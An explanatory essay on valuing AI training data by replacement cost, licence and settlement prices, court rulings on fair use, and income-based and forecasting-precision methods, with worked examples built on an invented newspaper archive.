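Whatever the right quantity of text, the cost of producing it indicates its value only if somebody would pay that cost, and there are several reasons to doubt that anybody would for general text. The first is that people wrote it for other purposes and were often paid for it. Readers and advertisers covered the hypothetical newspaper's $60 million before any AI developer existed. Training is an additional use of articles the paper would have published anyway, as leather is an additional use of cattle raised for beef, and in neither case is there a uniquely correct share of the original costs to charge to the additional use.

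Free substitutes also keep the price down. Kandpal and Raffel point to collections of public-domain and openly licensed text that hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words each, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that competition from public datasets limits prices in private markets. A developer with that much free text would pay for more only if it offered something the free text lacked.

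As in the national accounts, a value based on cost doesn't measure usefulness. At a fifth of a cent a word, a page of advertising copy and a page of a physics textbook have the same value. Using each writer's actual hours would be no better, since the same paragraph would be valued more highly if its writer had been slow. Using local wages would make a page written in a poor country worth less than an identical page written in a rich one, which is presumably one reason to prefer a single worldwide rate.

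### From value to money owed

Even a perfect estimate of cost would not settle what developers owe, because many developers can train on the same text. The 64 models in the study drew heavily on the same web. If each developer owed the full cost of its own corpus, writers would be paid the cost of the same work dozens of times. If the developers shared the cost, each one's share would depend on how many others were sharing it. Kandpal and Raffel don't add the 64 costs together, but they compare the full cost with each company's finances. For eight of the ten companies they considered, it exceeded a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it exceeded all of it.

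They also discuss the objection that a model learns from text as people do. In their example, a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make the company's products much faster and gets a promotion. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. On this view, the developer of a model that can write new text has transformed the text it was trained on, which could make the copying fair use under American copyright law. This was unsettled when they wrote.

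The best reply, made earlier in the paper, is that a language model can compete with the writers it learned from, whereas an engineer who has read a blog post hardly competes with the blogger. This seems to me a good reason for compensation, but it implies a different amount. The harm to a writer who loses customers is the lost income, which may be far more or far less than the value of the hours spent typing. An illustrator or translator may have lost a career, while a hobbyist whose old forum posts help to train a model has probably lost nothing.

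### Where developers do pay

For commissioned data, the cost of production is money that changes hands.

Developers buy expert answers, gradings and practice environments. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs doing the grading. The practice environments are often working copies of office software such as Salesforce and Excel (Palazzolo, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*). The data supplier Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 to make more of these environments. Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

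Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare the pricing to consulting, with an hourly rate for the expert plus a charge for the platform that finds the experts and checks their work. Mercor's rate page lists $75 to $200 or more an hour for expert judgement, as quoted in Lee's Korean article on data prices, *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (2026). The highest advertised rates are well above that, with recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Average pay may be lower than advertised rates, which are meant to attract people.

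The platform Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a financial document obtained by The Information. A developer therefore pays about $150 for an hour that earns the expert $100. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If it does, an hour that earns the expert $100 will cost the developer at least $227, and the price of commissioned data will be a poorer measure of the labour in it.

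Suppose a lawyer who earns $400 an hour takes three hours to write a 600-word model answer (the hours and length are invented). The lawyer earns $1,200 and the developer pays $1,800, or $3 a word, which is about 1,400 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate. At $3 a word, $1 billion would buy roughly 330 million words, about twice the invented archive but a tiny fraction of a pre-training corpus. Developers pay this much only for small amounts of material that they cannot get free.

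Some sellers charge by the item. In China, records of real users' behaviour sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $450), and a record of a complex job done across several software tools can sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500), according to 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation on a Chinese business news site. Prices for practice environments are harder to establish. *The data industry is still immature*, a post on a personal website, repeats a report that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on a single environment, but gives no evidence. A price per environment is also not comparable with a price per answer, because a model can practise in the same environment many thousands of times.

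### How much they spend

Suppliers' revenues are the best available evidence of total spending, because developers rarely publish their data budgets. Surge AI's revenue was about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes report that 虎嗅网 cites. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025), relaying Reuters, put Surge AI's annual revenue above $1 billion. Hornstein and Weinberg report that Handshake has raised its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. That figure is gross, which presumably means before Handshake pays its contractors.

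Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to a post by Foody reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds actual revenue over the past year. According to 茄子, Mercor's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million, or around $560 million, came from developers of AI models. Mercor has told investors to expect annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

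The latest figures for these three suppliers total about $4 billion a year. This total combines figures from different dates and leaves out other suppliers, including Scale AI, as well as the developers' own staff. It may also count some money twice if suppliers subcontract to one another. Ali Ansari, who runs a smaller supplier called Micro1, estimated the whole market at $10–15 billion in late 2025 and predicted it would reach nearly $100 billion within two years, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. The known revenues don't confirm his estimate, and he has an obvious interest in a high forecast.

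Less information is available on what buyers spend. *The Economics of Reinforcement Learning* (Cuofano, January 2026) reported that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion a year on practice environments. This is a second-hand account of a plan, but $1 billion would be about a fortieth of Anthropic's annualised spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. In November, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relayed a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. 虎嗅网 puts the entire Chinese budget for advanced data at between one and two billion yuan, or roughly $150–300 million. The two estimates can both be right only if they cover different things, for instance if 虎嗅网's figure leaves out routine labelling or purchases abroad.

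Commissioned data therefore costs developers billions of dollars a year. It appears to cost far less than computing at the only developer for which both figures are available. This does not contradict Kandpal and Raffel, whose claim was about what developers *should* pay.

A developer that commissions data must expect it to be worth at least its price, which nobody can say of a trillion words of replacement text. But that expectation can be wrong, and buyers don't always get the labour they pay for. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The workers labelled the first 5% carefully, presumably because the buyer would check it, and padded out the other 95%. Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data does not, so they evidently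 don't treat price as a measure of usefulness.

### When replacement cost is the right measure

Replacement cost is most useful to a buyer choosing between licensing existing data and commissioning new data, because it sets an upper limit on a sensible licence fee. Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about local government better, and its tests suggest that 5,000 new articles, written to order, would help as much as the invented archive. At $300 each for the journalists and $150 each for a platform, the articles would cost $2.25 million. The developer should not pay more than that for the archive, with some adjustment for speed and legal safety, even though the newspaper spent $60 million producing it. If free text would do nearly as well, the limit is lower still.

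The calculation works because the developer could commission a dataset that would do the same job, and would do so if the licence cost too much. None of this is true of a whole pre-training corpus. No developer would hire people to type five trillion words, so the cost of doing so puts no practical limit on what it would pay for words that already exist.

Replacement cost can also fall while the data stays just as useful. As models get better at writing, the cost of producing 160 million passable words drops towards the cost of running a computer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think synthetic data can replace some human data, but not the diversity of real data, particularly on unusual cases and new subjects. Some of the archive cannot be replaced at any price, such as the newspaper's report of a 1996 town council meeting, if it is the only record of what the councillors said.

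## Reading value from licences, settlements and sales

When a developer pays for permission to use a text, the price is evidence of what the text is worth. Valuers who use the market approach collect deals for similar data and find out which rights each buyer got. They convert the prices to a common unit, such as dollars per word, and adjust them for differences between those deals and the data they are valuing. Then they state a range, because the adjustments are partly guesswork. Every step is harder for training data than for houses, which are fairly easy to value this way because many sale prices are public and most buyers get much the same rights.

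### The deals on record

The 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented for 2020 to 2025 are a reasonable place to start. In what they call aggregate licensing, a buyer pays a fixed fee for access to a whole collection for a limited time. In per-unit pricing, the buyer pays for each book, song or minute of video. Other buyers pay for work on existing data, such as labelling, or commission new data. These are some of the prices:

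| Seller and buyer | What was on sale | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | News archive and other journalism | Over $250 million across five years |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | Feed of users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI, 2024 | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
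| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title |
| Independent labels and European music firms, 2024 | Songs | €0.30–2 a track |
| Video makers with OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | Unpublished footage | $1–4 a minute |
| Freepik and unnamed AI firms, 2024 | About 200 million images | 2–4 cents an image |

Only about 15 of the 24 entries give a price for a licence, and only a handful of those give a price per item. Outsiders cannot work out what OpenAI paid News Corp per article, for example, because the number of articles is not public. The other entries include two corporate investments, a lawsuit settlement, several deals with undisclosed terms, and the annual revenue of two companies.

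The per-item prices are hard to compare. HarperCollins's fee for one book would license about 170,000 of Freepik's images, but a model doesn't necessarily learn 170,000 times as much from the book as from one image.

A valuer also needs to convert annual fees before comparing them with a one-off price. Five yearly payments of $60 million are worth about $227 million today at a 10% annual discount rate. This figure is still not quite the price of the data, because Google loses access to new posts when the licence ends, but a model it has already trained retains what it learned.

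### From training to answers

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, keeps a longer and more recent list of 99 deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas by Kelly's count training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50% of deals. More of the money now pays for chatbots to look up publishers' articles and draw on them when answering questions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. The real decline is therefore probably smaller than they suggest, and Kelly does not think training deals are finished.

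The change matters for valuation because a developer needs to train on an old article only once or a few times, but it needs today's news every day. Some publishers now charge by use. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed a usage-based deal with Amazon covering its Nova AI model and its Alexa assistant. Yelp's deal with OpenAI includes a button that lets a user ask a plumber for a quote, so Yelp gets customers as part of its return.

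Many deals bundle several uses. Meta signed seven deals with publishers in December 2025 and has since signed one with Condé Nast, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). An executive at one of the first seven publishers, People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith), called its agreement "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee. Davies links the deals to Meta's AI assistant, whose users ask about local news, sport and politics, although the stated purpose of the first seven was to bring the publishers' content into Meta's language model. An outsider can't tell how much of such a fee pays for training.

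Tobitt notes that publishers also commonly get to use the AI company's technology. Google announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025. The deals do not mention licensing, and Google describes them as building on existing partnerships.

### The authors' settlement as a price

The best-documented price for books comes from a lawsuit. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay a class of authors and publishers $1.5 billion. A federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement was the largest known in an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). AP (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 a book. Dividing $1.5 billion by the exact count of 482,460 books in Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025) gives $3,109.

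The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), as filed in court, sets a unit price. Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each book it added to the list beyond 500,000.

Owners will receive almost the same amount. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the court awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million in fees and $2.6 million in expenses, and reserved $18.2 million for administration. That leaves about $1,378 million for owners. They had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026, and the agreement shares any unclaimed money among those who claimed. Each claimed book should therefore bring in about $3,100 before interest, an amount its author and publisher may have to split.

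In return, the owners gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books up to 25 August 2025. This covers downloading them from two pirate libraries, scanning them, keeping them, and using them to develop and train models. The owners kept their claims over other books, anything Anthropic did after that date, and anything its models write. The agreement states that it is not a licence to train on any copyrighted work, and it requires Anthropic to destroy the files.

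The $3,000 may not have paid for commercial training. AP describes the case as being about training Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on pirated copies. But *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, reports that Anthropic certified it did not use the pirated files in any commercial model. If so, Anthropic paid mainly for downloading and keeping the books.

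A settlement measures legal exposure, because a defendant will pay any sum smaller than its expected damages plus its legal costs, however much or little its models learned from the works. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner does not have to prove any loss. For the 482,460 books in Anthropic's settlement, the possible total ran from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

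The payments also have little to do with each book's usefulness. Every listed book earns the same amount, whether it is a standard history or an obscure diet guide. The class included only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books, so most earned nothing. Spreading the same money over, say, five million books would have given each $300.

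Some class members objected that the sum was too small. The judge rejected their argument because she compared the payment with the risk, cost and delay of continuing the lawsuit. That is the right test for a settlement, but it does not measure what the data is worth.

### How court rulings set the price of permission

A developer that could copy a text without permission will pay no more for a licence than it expects unlicensed copying to cost. Suppose the invented newspaper archive consists of 10,000 daily issues and a court would award $3,000 for each, or $30 million in all. If the newspaper has a 25% chance of winning and the developer would spend $2 million on lawyers, copying without permission has an expected cost of $9.5 million. The developer should not pay more than that for a licence, and should pay less if the archive is worth less to it or if it can get a substitute for less.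 If a ruling in another case cut the newspaper's chances to 5%, the limit would fall to $3.5 million, although the articles would be as useful as before.

A developer can commission new articles instead of using the archive in future, but this does not remove its liability for copying it has already done, so a settlement can cost more than a licence would have.

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use is transformative (roughly, whether it serves a different purpose from the original) and whether it harms the market for the original. Three American cases have produced rulings on AI training, and these rulings have opposing effects on the price of training data.

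In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. On this view, a developer has to pay only for one copy of a book to train on it. A publisher can charge $5,000 only if it offers something extra, such as clean files or legal certainty in case another court disagrees.

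Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the same month, but stressed that the authors lost because of the evidence and arguments they presented. Contreras (2026), a University of Utah law professor, summarises the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, and attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering on the authors' side. Authors who can prove that a model damages their sales may therefore have a strong case. The case continues over whether Meta also shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

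On 29 September 2026, the developer lost in the first American appeal ruling on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The developer, a start-up called Ross Intelligence, had trained a rival to Thomson Reuters' legal research service, Westlaw, on the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write of the points of law in each case. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the summaries were original enough for copyright, and that the use was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly and used them for a very similar purpose.

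This ruling raises the price of specialist data when the buyer wants to compete with the seller. Such data may even be unavailable at any price. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that it had refused Ross a licence. The effect on general chatbots is less clear, because their purpose is further from that of a legal database. The decision binds federal courts in only a few eastern states, not in California or New York, where many of the largest cases are.

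The trial judge in the Ross case counted harm to a *potential* market for legal training data against the start-up, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains. If other courts do the same, each licence that a developer signs helps to prove that a market exists and weakens the next developer's defence. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list from a rights-holders' group, presents the deals as evidence of a robust and expanding market. Developers have an incentive to play down the market, which might be one reason to call a payment a partnership. Traverse Legal's *AI Copyright Litigation* treats both the existence of a real licensing market and its legal weight as open questions.

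Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that has represented Anthropic, saw judges moving towards the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but did not expect final answers in 2026. The New York Times's case against OpenAI was still pending in July.

In November 2025, the High Court in Britain dismissed Getty Images' copyright claims against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Cousins (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any copying had taken place in the UK. The ruling therefore left open whether developers need a licence to train in Britain, but gave those that train elsewhere little reason to buy one. Press Gazette reports that Getty won permission in December 2025 to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy". If a model trained abroad can count as an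 infringing copy when it is imported into Britain, owners of British content will be able to charge for training wherever it happens.

In the EU, a 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved its rights. Where that exception covers AI training, the price of a work is in effect zero unless its owner has opted out and can negotiate. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that the exception did not protect OpenAI when its models had memorised German song lyrics, which strengthens the position of owners whose work a model can repeat. A Hungarian court has referred a dispute over a chatbot's use of press articles to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answers, unlike the Munich ruling, bind courts in every member state.

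### The invented archive at market prices

HarperCollins's price is the easiest to apply to the archive because it is set per title. If a title averages 70,000 words, $5,000 a title is 7.1 cents a word, and the archive's 160 million words would be worth about $11.4 million, or $57 an article. If titles averaged 90,000 words, the archive would be worth about $8.9 million.

The estimate depends more on the choice of unit than on the length of the books. The archive would be worth $6.9 million at the settlement's $3,000 for every 70,000 words, $30 million at $3,000 for each of its 10,000 issues, and $600 million at $3,000 for each of its 200,000 articles. American law generally treats the parts of a compilation as one work when setting damages, so a court would be more likely to count issues than articles. But a developer has no reason to use the court's unit when choosing what to license.

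The $11.4 million is for non-exclusive use, in cash, with no right to reproduce whole passages, since HarperCollins's deal limits verbatim output. Different terms would change the fee:

| Terms (all percentages invented) | Fee |
|---|---|
| As in the HarperCollins deal | $11.4 million |
| The developer may also show articles in answers, for half as much again | $17.1 million |
| The newspaper takes a fifth of the fee in credits, which it values at half their face value | $10.3 million |
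| The licence is exclusive, at double the fee | $22.9 million |
| The developer gets an 80% bulk discount | $2.3 million |

Display rights would raise the fee without making the archive more valuable for training. To estimate training value from a news deal that includes them, a valuer has to subtract the part of the fee that covers display rights, which the seller rarely discloses.

Credits for using an AI company's models cost the company less than their face value and may be worth less to the publisher too, particularly if it would not otherwise have bought that much computing. News Corp's deal included substantial credits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that credits also tie the publisher to the AI company, because switching becomes expensive once it has built the models into its own systems.

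The evidence for an exclusivity premium is weak. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth roughly $50 million a year, as their example. But Davies reports that in March 2026 News Corp signed a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Either the OpenAI deal was exclusive only in some narrow sense or the exclusivity did not last. A seller that can get about the same fee from a second buyer should want at least double for exclusivity.

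Bulk discounts probably make the biggest difference. At 7.1 cents a word, a trillion-word corpus would cost $71 billion, which no developer pays. Google's deal with Reddit suggests how steep the discount can be. Assuming Reddit's users write 40 billion words a year, which is probably low, Google pays at most 0.15 cents a word. At that rate the archive would be worth $240,000. Edited journalism should fetch more per word than forum comments, but no published deal shows how much more.

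A valuer might reasonably value permission to train on the archive, and nothing else, at $2 million to $11 million. The lower figure depends on an invented discount and the upper figure on a single book deal. A developer that already has plenty of news might offer less than $2 million.

### Why a price can be far from the value

A sale only shows that the price was somewhere between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. For an archive, that gap can be very large because licensing costs the publisher very little. Kelly calls the income "gravy" and thinks that News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI may exceed the profit of most of its publications. If a licence would cost a newspaper $500,000 in lost readers and earn the developer $20 million, any price between those figures would suit both, and the actual price would depend on who bargains better.

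Buyers usually have more bargaining power because there are few of them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 deals and found a relatively concentrated market in which the same large AI companies appear repeatedly. A newspaper that turns down two or three of them may have nobody else to sell to, while a developer that cannot agree with one newspaper can try another or use free public text.

Secrecy makes this worse, since a seller that doesn't know what others received can't ask for the same. Meta's partners have disclosed little about their terms. People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but did not say how much each paid. Better-informed sellers do better. Kelly thinks the New York Times sued OpenAI quickly because it had learned from an earlier $100 million deal with Google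 what its content could earn.

The deals that become public are also a poor sample. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas gathered theirs from announcements, company filings and press reports, and call the result incomplete but representative. The claim that it is representative is doubtful, because announcements and press reports favour famous sellers and large sums. Kelly describes big publishers as having lawyers, small ones as mostly wanting chatbots to mention them, and those in the middle as having neither advantage. Individual writers are usually too small for an AI company to deal with. Most sources have therefore never been priced, and a price taken only from completed deals overstates what a typical website could charge.

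Some fees also settle lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, for example, ended its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement with the company, according to Tobitt. Separating the price of the journalism from the price of dropping the case would be impossible, and the two sides may never have done so themselves.

### Sales of datasets and companies

Buying data outright avoids some of these problems, because the buyer gets all the rights at once, but outright sales of AI training datasets seldom become public. The closest known deals are licences for a whole collection. For example, the medical data company Tempus received $200 million over three years for access to anonymised patient and genetic records that few other companies could supply. That is nearly as much as OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp over five years.

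Buyers sometimes pay for a stake in a data company. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which organises people to label and check training data. That price values the whole company at about $29 billion. Little of that can be the value of a dataset, since Scale AI mainly produces data for its customers. Meta was paying for the company's workforce, customers and methods, and its chief executive moved to Meta as part of the deal.

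The other corporate deal that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list is Salesforce's purchase of Informatica for about $8 billion. Informatica sells software that helps companies combine and manage their own data, so the price is almost no evidence of what any data is worth.

To estimate the data's value from such a price, valuers subtract the value of everything else the buyer got. Suppose somebody buys the invented newspaper for $50 million. Its building and equipment are worth $10 million, and its name, subscribers and advertising contracts are worth $32 million. The remaining $8 million would be the value of the archive and anything the valuer left out. But an error of up to 10% in the $42 million subtracted could put the archive's value anywhere between $3.8 million and $12.2 million. This method becomes less reliable as the data's share of the company's value gets smaller.

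## Estimating value from the income data brings

A developer bidding for an archive would like to know how much more money it will make with the archive than without it. As a formula, the income approach adds up that difference over the years in which the data stays useful:

V = Σ (Iₜ − Jₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Iₜ is the holder's income in year t with the data, Jₜ is its income in the same year without the data, and r is the discount rate, which converts future money into today's money. Income means revenue minus the cost of earning it, such as the computing power that extra customers use. If the difference is D in the first year and then shrinks by a fixed share δ every year, the sum simplifies to:

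V = D ÷ (r + δ)

A house that earns the same rent every year is the special case in which δ is zero.

### The invented archive, valued for one developer

Suppose a developer trains its assistant on the invented newspaper archive, and the assistant's better answers about the town bring in an extra $1 million in the first year. The extra income then falls by a third a year, the rate at which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes data loses value. If the developer uses a discount rate of 10%, the archive is worth $1 million ÷ (0.10 + 0.333), or about $2.3 million. More than three-quarters of that comes from the first three years.

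| Change to one assumption | Value of the archive |
|---|---|
| No change | $2.3 million |
| Discount rate of 5% | $2.6 million |
| Discount rate of 20% | $1.9 million |
| Income falls by 10% a year | $5.0 million |
| Income falls by 76% a year | $1.2 million |
| First-year income of $100,000 | $230,000 |
| First-year income of $10 million | $23 million |

The discount rate has little effect on the estimated value, because most of the income arrives early. The rate of decline matters more, and the first-year figure matters most, because any error in it carries over in full to the value. That figure can't be observed, because the developer knows what it earned with the archive but has to estimate what it would have earned in the same months without it.

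The difference can also be tiny compared with the developer's other revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). At that rate, $1 million a year is about 0.003% of revenue, far less than sales vary from week to week for other reasons.

The income without the archive also depends on what the developer and its rivals would do. If the developer could have earned $900,000 of the $1 million by using free text instead, the archive adds only $100,000 a year and is worth $230,000. If every developer trains on the archive, all their assistants improve and possibly none of them gains customers. The archive would then be useful to the public but bring no developer extra income.

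The $2.3 million is within the $2 million to $11 million range estimated from licence prices, but this does not support either estimate, because the $1 million in first-year income is made up. With $5 million in the first year, the archive would be worth $11.5 million. The newspaper's extra income from AI is mainly licence fees, so a seller using the income approach still depends on the market price.

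The same data can also be worth very different amounts to different holders. *The Missing Value of Firms' Data* (Balsinde, 2025) summarises a talk by Laura Veldkamp, an economist at Columbia University, on research into what investors would pay for financial data. The value of identical data ranged from $10 to $1.2 million, depending on factors such as the investor's wealth and trading frequency.

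### Treating data as forecasting accuracy

Economists cannot observe the same company both with and without its data, but they can compare companies that forecast well with companies that forecast badly. The most detailed study of this kind, *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026), assumes that companies use data to predict such things as demand, costs and stock levels, and that better predictions lead to better decisions and higher profits. It therefore measures how accurately each company forecasts its own revenue, and uses that accuracy, rather than a direct count, as the measure of how much data the company has.

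Many listed American companies announce early in the year how much revenue they expect. Bhutani and colleagues compared these announcements with the revenue the companies later reported, using 12,525 firm-years (one company in one year) from the two decades to 2022. They squared the percentage errors and subtracted an estimate of the part caused by unforeseeable shocks.

A few companies made enormous errors, which raised the average squared error to about nine times the median, so the results were scaled to describe the median company. The median company's remaining squared error was 0.0018, equivalent to an error of about 4%.

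They then estimated how accurately an outsider could predict the company's revenue from its past revenue alone. The squared error was 0.0063, or a miss of about 8%. Precision is one divided by the squared error, so the public information gives a precision of 159, compared with 563 for the company's own forecasts. They attribute the difference of 404 to data that only the company has.

### How fast this kind of data goes out of date

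The study also estimates depreciation instead of assuming it. A company's forecasts rely on what it knows about current conditions, and conditions change. The share of its data that it loses in a year is:

1 − 1 ÷ (ρ² + σ²Ω)

Ω is the company's stock of data, measured as precision. ρ is the share of this year's departure from normal conditions that carries over into next year, and σ² is the variance of the new shocks that each year brings. For the median company, ρ is 0.815, σ² is 0.0063 and Ω is 563:

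1 − 1 ÷ (0.815² + 0.0063 × 563) = 1 − 1 ÷ (0.66 + 3.55) = 0.76

The median company therefore loses about 76% of its data in a year, more than twice the bureau's rate, and has only about 6% left after two years. In *Comment on “The Missing Value of Data”*, written for the conference that discussed the paper, Fernald (2026) calls the result "barely a capital stock at all". At this rate most of the benefit arrives within a year, so the data only just lasts long enough to count as an asset in the national accounts.

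The formula also implies that companies with more data lose a larger share of it. A company with a precision of 100 would lose 23% a year, and one with a precision of 1,126, twice the median, would lose 87%. This is because even a company that knew everything about this year could predict next year with a precision of only 1 ÷ σ², or 159.

The study's figure of 159 for public information equals that limit, so the study already assumes that everybody knows last year's conditions almost perfectly. Yet its model adds another 96 for a company's old private data, which is the 24% of 404 that survives the year. If last year's conditions are already public, it is hard to see what old private data could add. Correcting this would make the data even less like a lasting asset.

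The 76% describes data about a company's own sales, which change quickly, so it can't be assumed to hold for training data in general. If the subject never changes, ρ is 1, σ² is 0 and the formula gives no depreciation. A newspaper's report of a 1996 council meeting is close to that case, while its restaurant listings are closer to the sales data. An archive contains both, so a single rate would overstate depreciation for the report and understate it for the listings.

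Depreciation estimates differ even for business data. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) uses the same formula but takes its inputs from economy-wide productivity, with a ρ of 0.98 and a σ² of 0.0026. At a precision of 563, those inputs would give depreciation of 59% a year.

Faster depreciation can increase the estimated value of data. When Farboodi and Veldkamp replaced their depreciation formula with a slower fixed rate of 6.6% a year, the value of each year's new data fell by about half. Their method infers how much data companies have from how well they forecast. If old data lasts longer, companies need less new data each year to maintain that stock, so the estimate of new data is lower.

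### From accuracy to dollars

To convert precision into money, Bhutani and colleagues estimated how much more profit companies make when they forecast better. They compared each company with itself in other years, adjusting for its size and the state of the economy. When a company's squared error fell by 1%, its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold) rose by 0.011%. The median company's private data cuts its squared error by 71%, which corresponds to about 1.4% more gross profit.

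The link could also run the other way, because a company with more sales gets more data from its customers. In the study, a 1% rise in last year's gross profit goes with a fall of about 0.43% in this year's squared forecast error. To allow for this, the economists simulated 1,000 companies over 100 years and adjusted the simulation until it roughly reproduced both relationships. It matched the effect of forecasts on profits closely (0.010% in the simulation against 0.011% in the data) and the effect of profits on forecasts less well (0.35% against 0.43%).

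The model let them compare a company with and without some of its data, which they could not do with real companies. They calculated what the median company is worth with all its data, then what it would be worth without the data it acquired that year. The difference was about $700 per employee in most years, in 2002 prices. They doubled this figure to account for customers who pay in data, then multiplied it by the number of people employed in the United States, which gave a total of about 1.5% of GDP.

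This last step extrapolates a long way from listed companies that publish forecasts. If only those companies had valuable data, the total would be 0.1% of GDP. Bhutani and colleagues respond that the total would have been higher than 1.5% if they had extrapolated from the smallest fifth of their companies, which are presumably more like the average American business.

The share of GDP barely changed over two decades, although the amount of new data roughly doubled. Once a company forecasts well, more data improves its forecasts only a little, and the study found that these diminishing returns almost exactly offset the growth in data.

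The economists also tried to value data that companies buy. Visa estimated that it had helped clients earn over $5 billion in extra revenue, and it reported more than 3,000 consulting projects in 2024. That works out to $1.67 million a project, about a quarter of the study's $7.3 million estimate (in 2024 prices) for the median company's own new data. The comparison is weak because the $5 billion is the seller's own claim, counts revenue rather than profit, and includes the benefit of Visa's advice.

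### When customers pay with data

A company that offers a free app gets data about its users in return, so the exchange is a kind of barter. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that a company can sensibly give its product away if the data is valuable enough. They estimate that counting the value of customers' data would have raised American GDP by 3–6% a year between 2003 and 2018.

Many ordinary purchases are partly barter too. Balsinde gives the example of a supermarket loyalty card, where the customer hands over data and gets a lower price.

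Bhutani and colleagues doubled their estimate to account for barter. In their example, a shop gives a customer food worth $1 in return for data worth $1. This exchange adds nothing to GDP, but it would have added $2 if the shop and the customer had sold each other the food and the data for cash. The researchers therefore count the value of the data twice, once as investment by the shop and once as consumption that the customer received without paying money.

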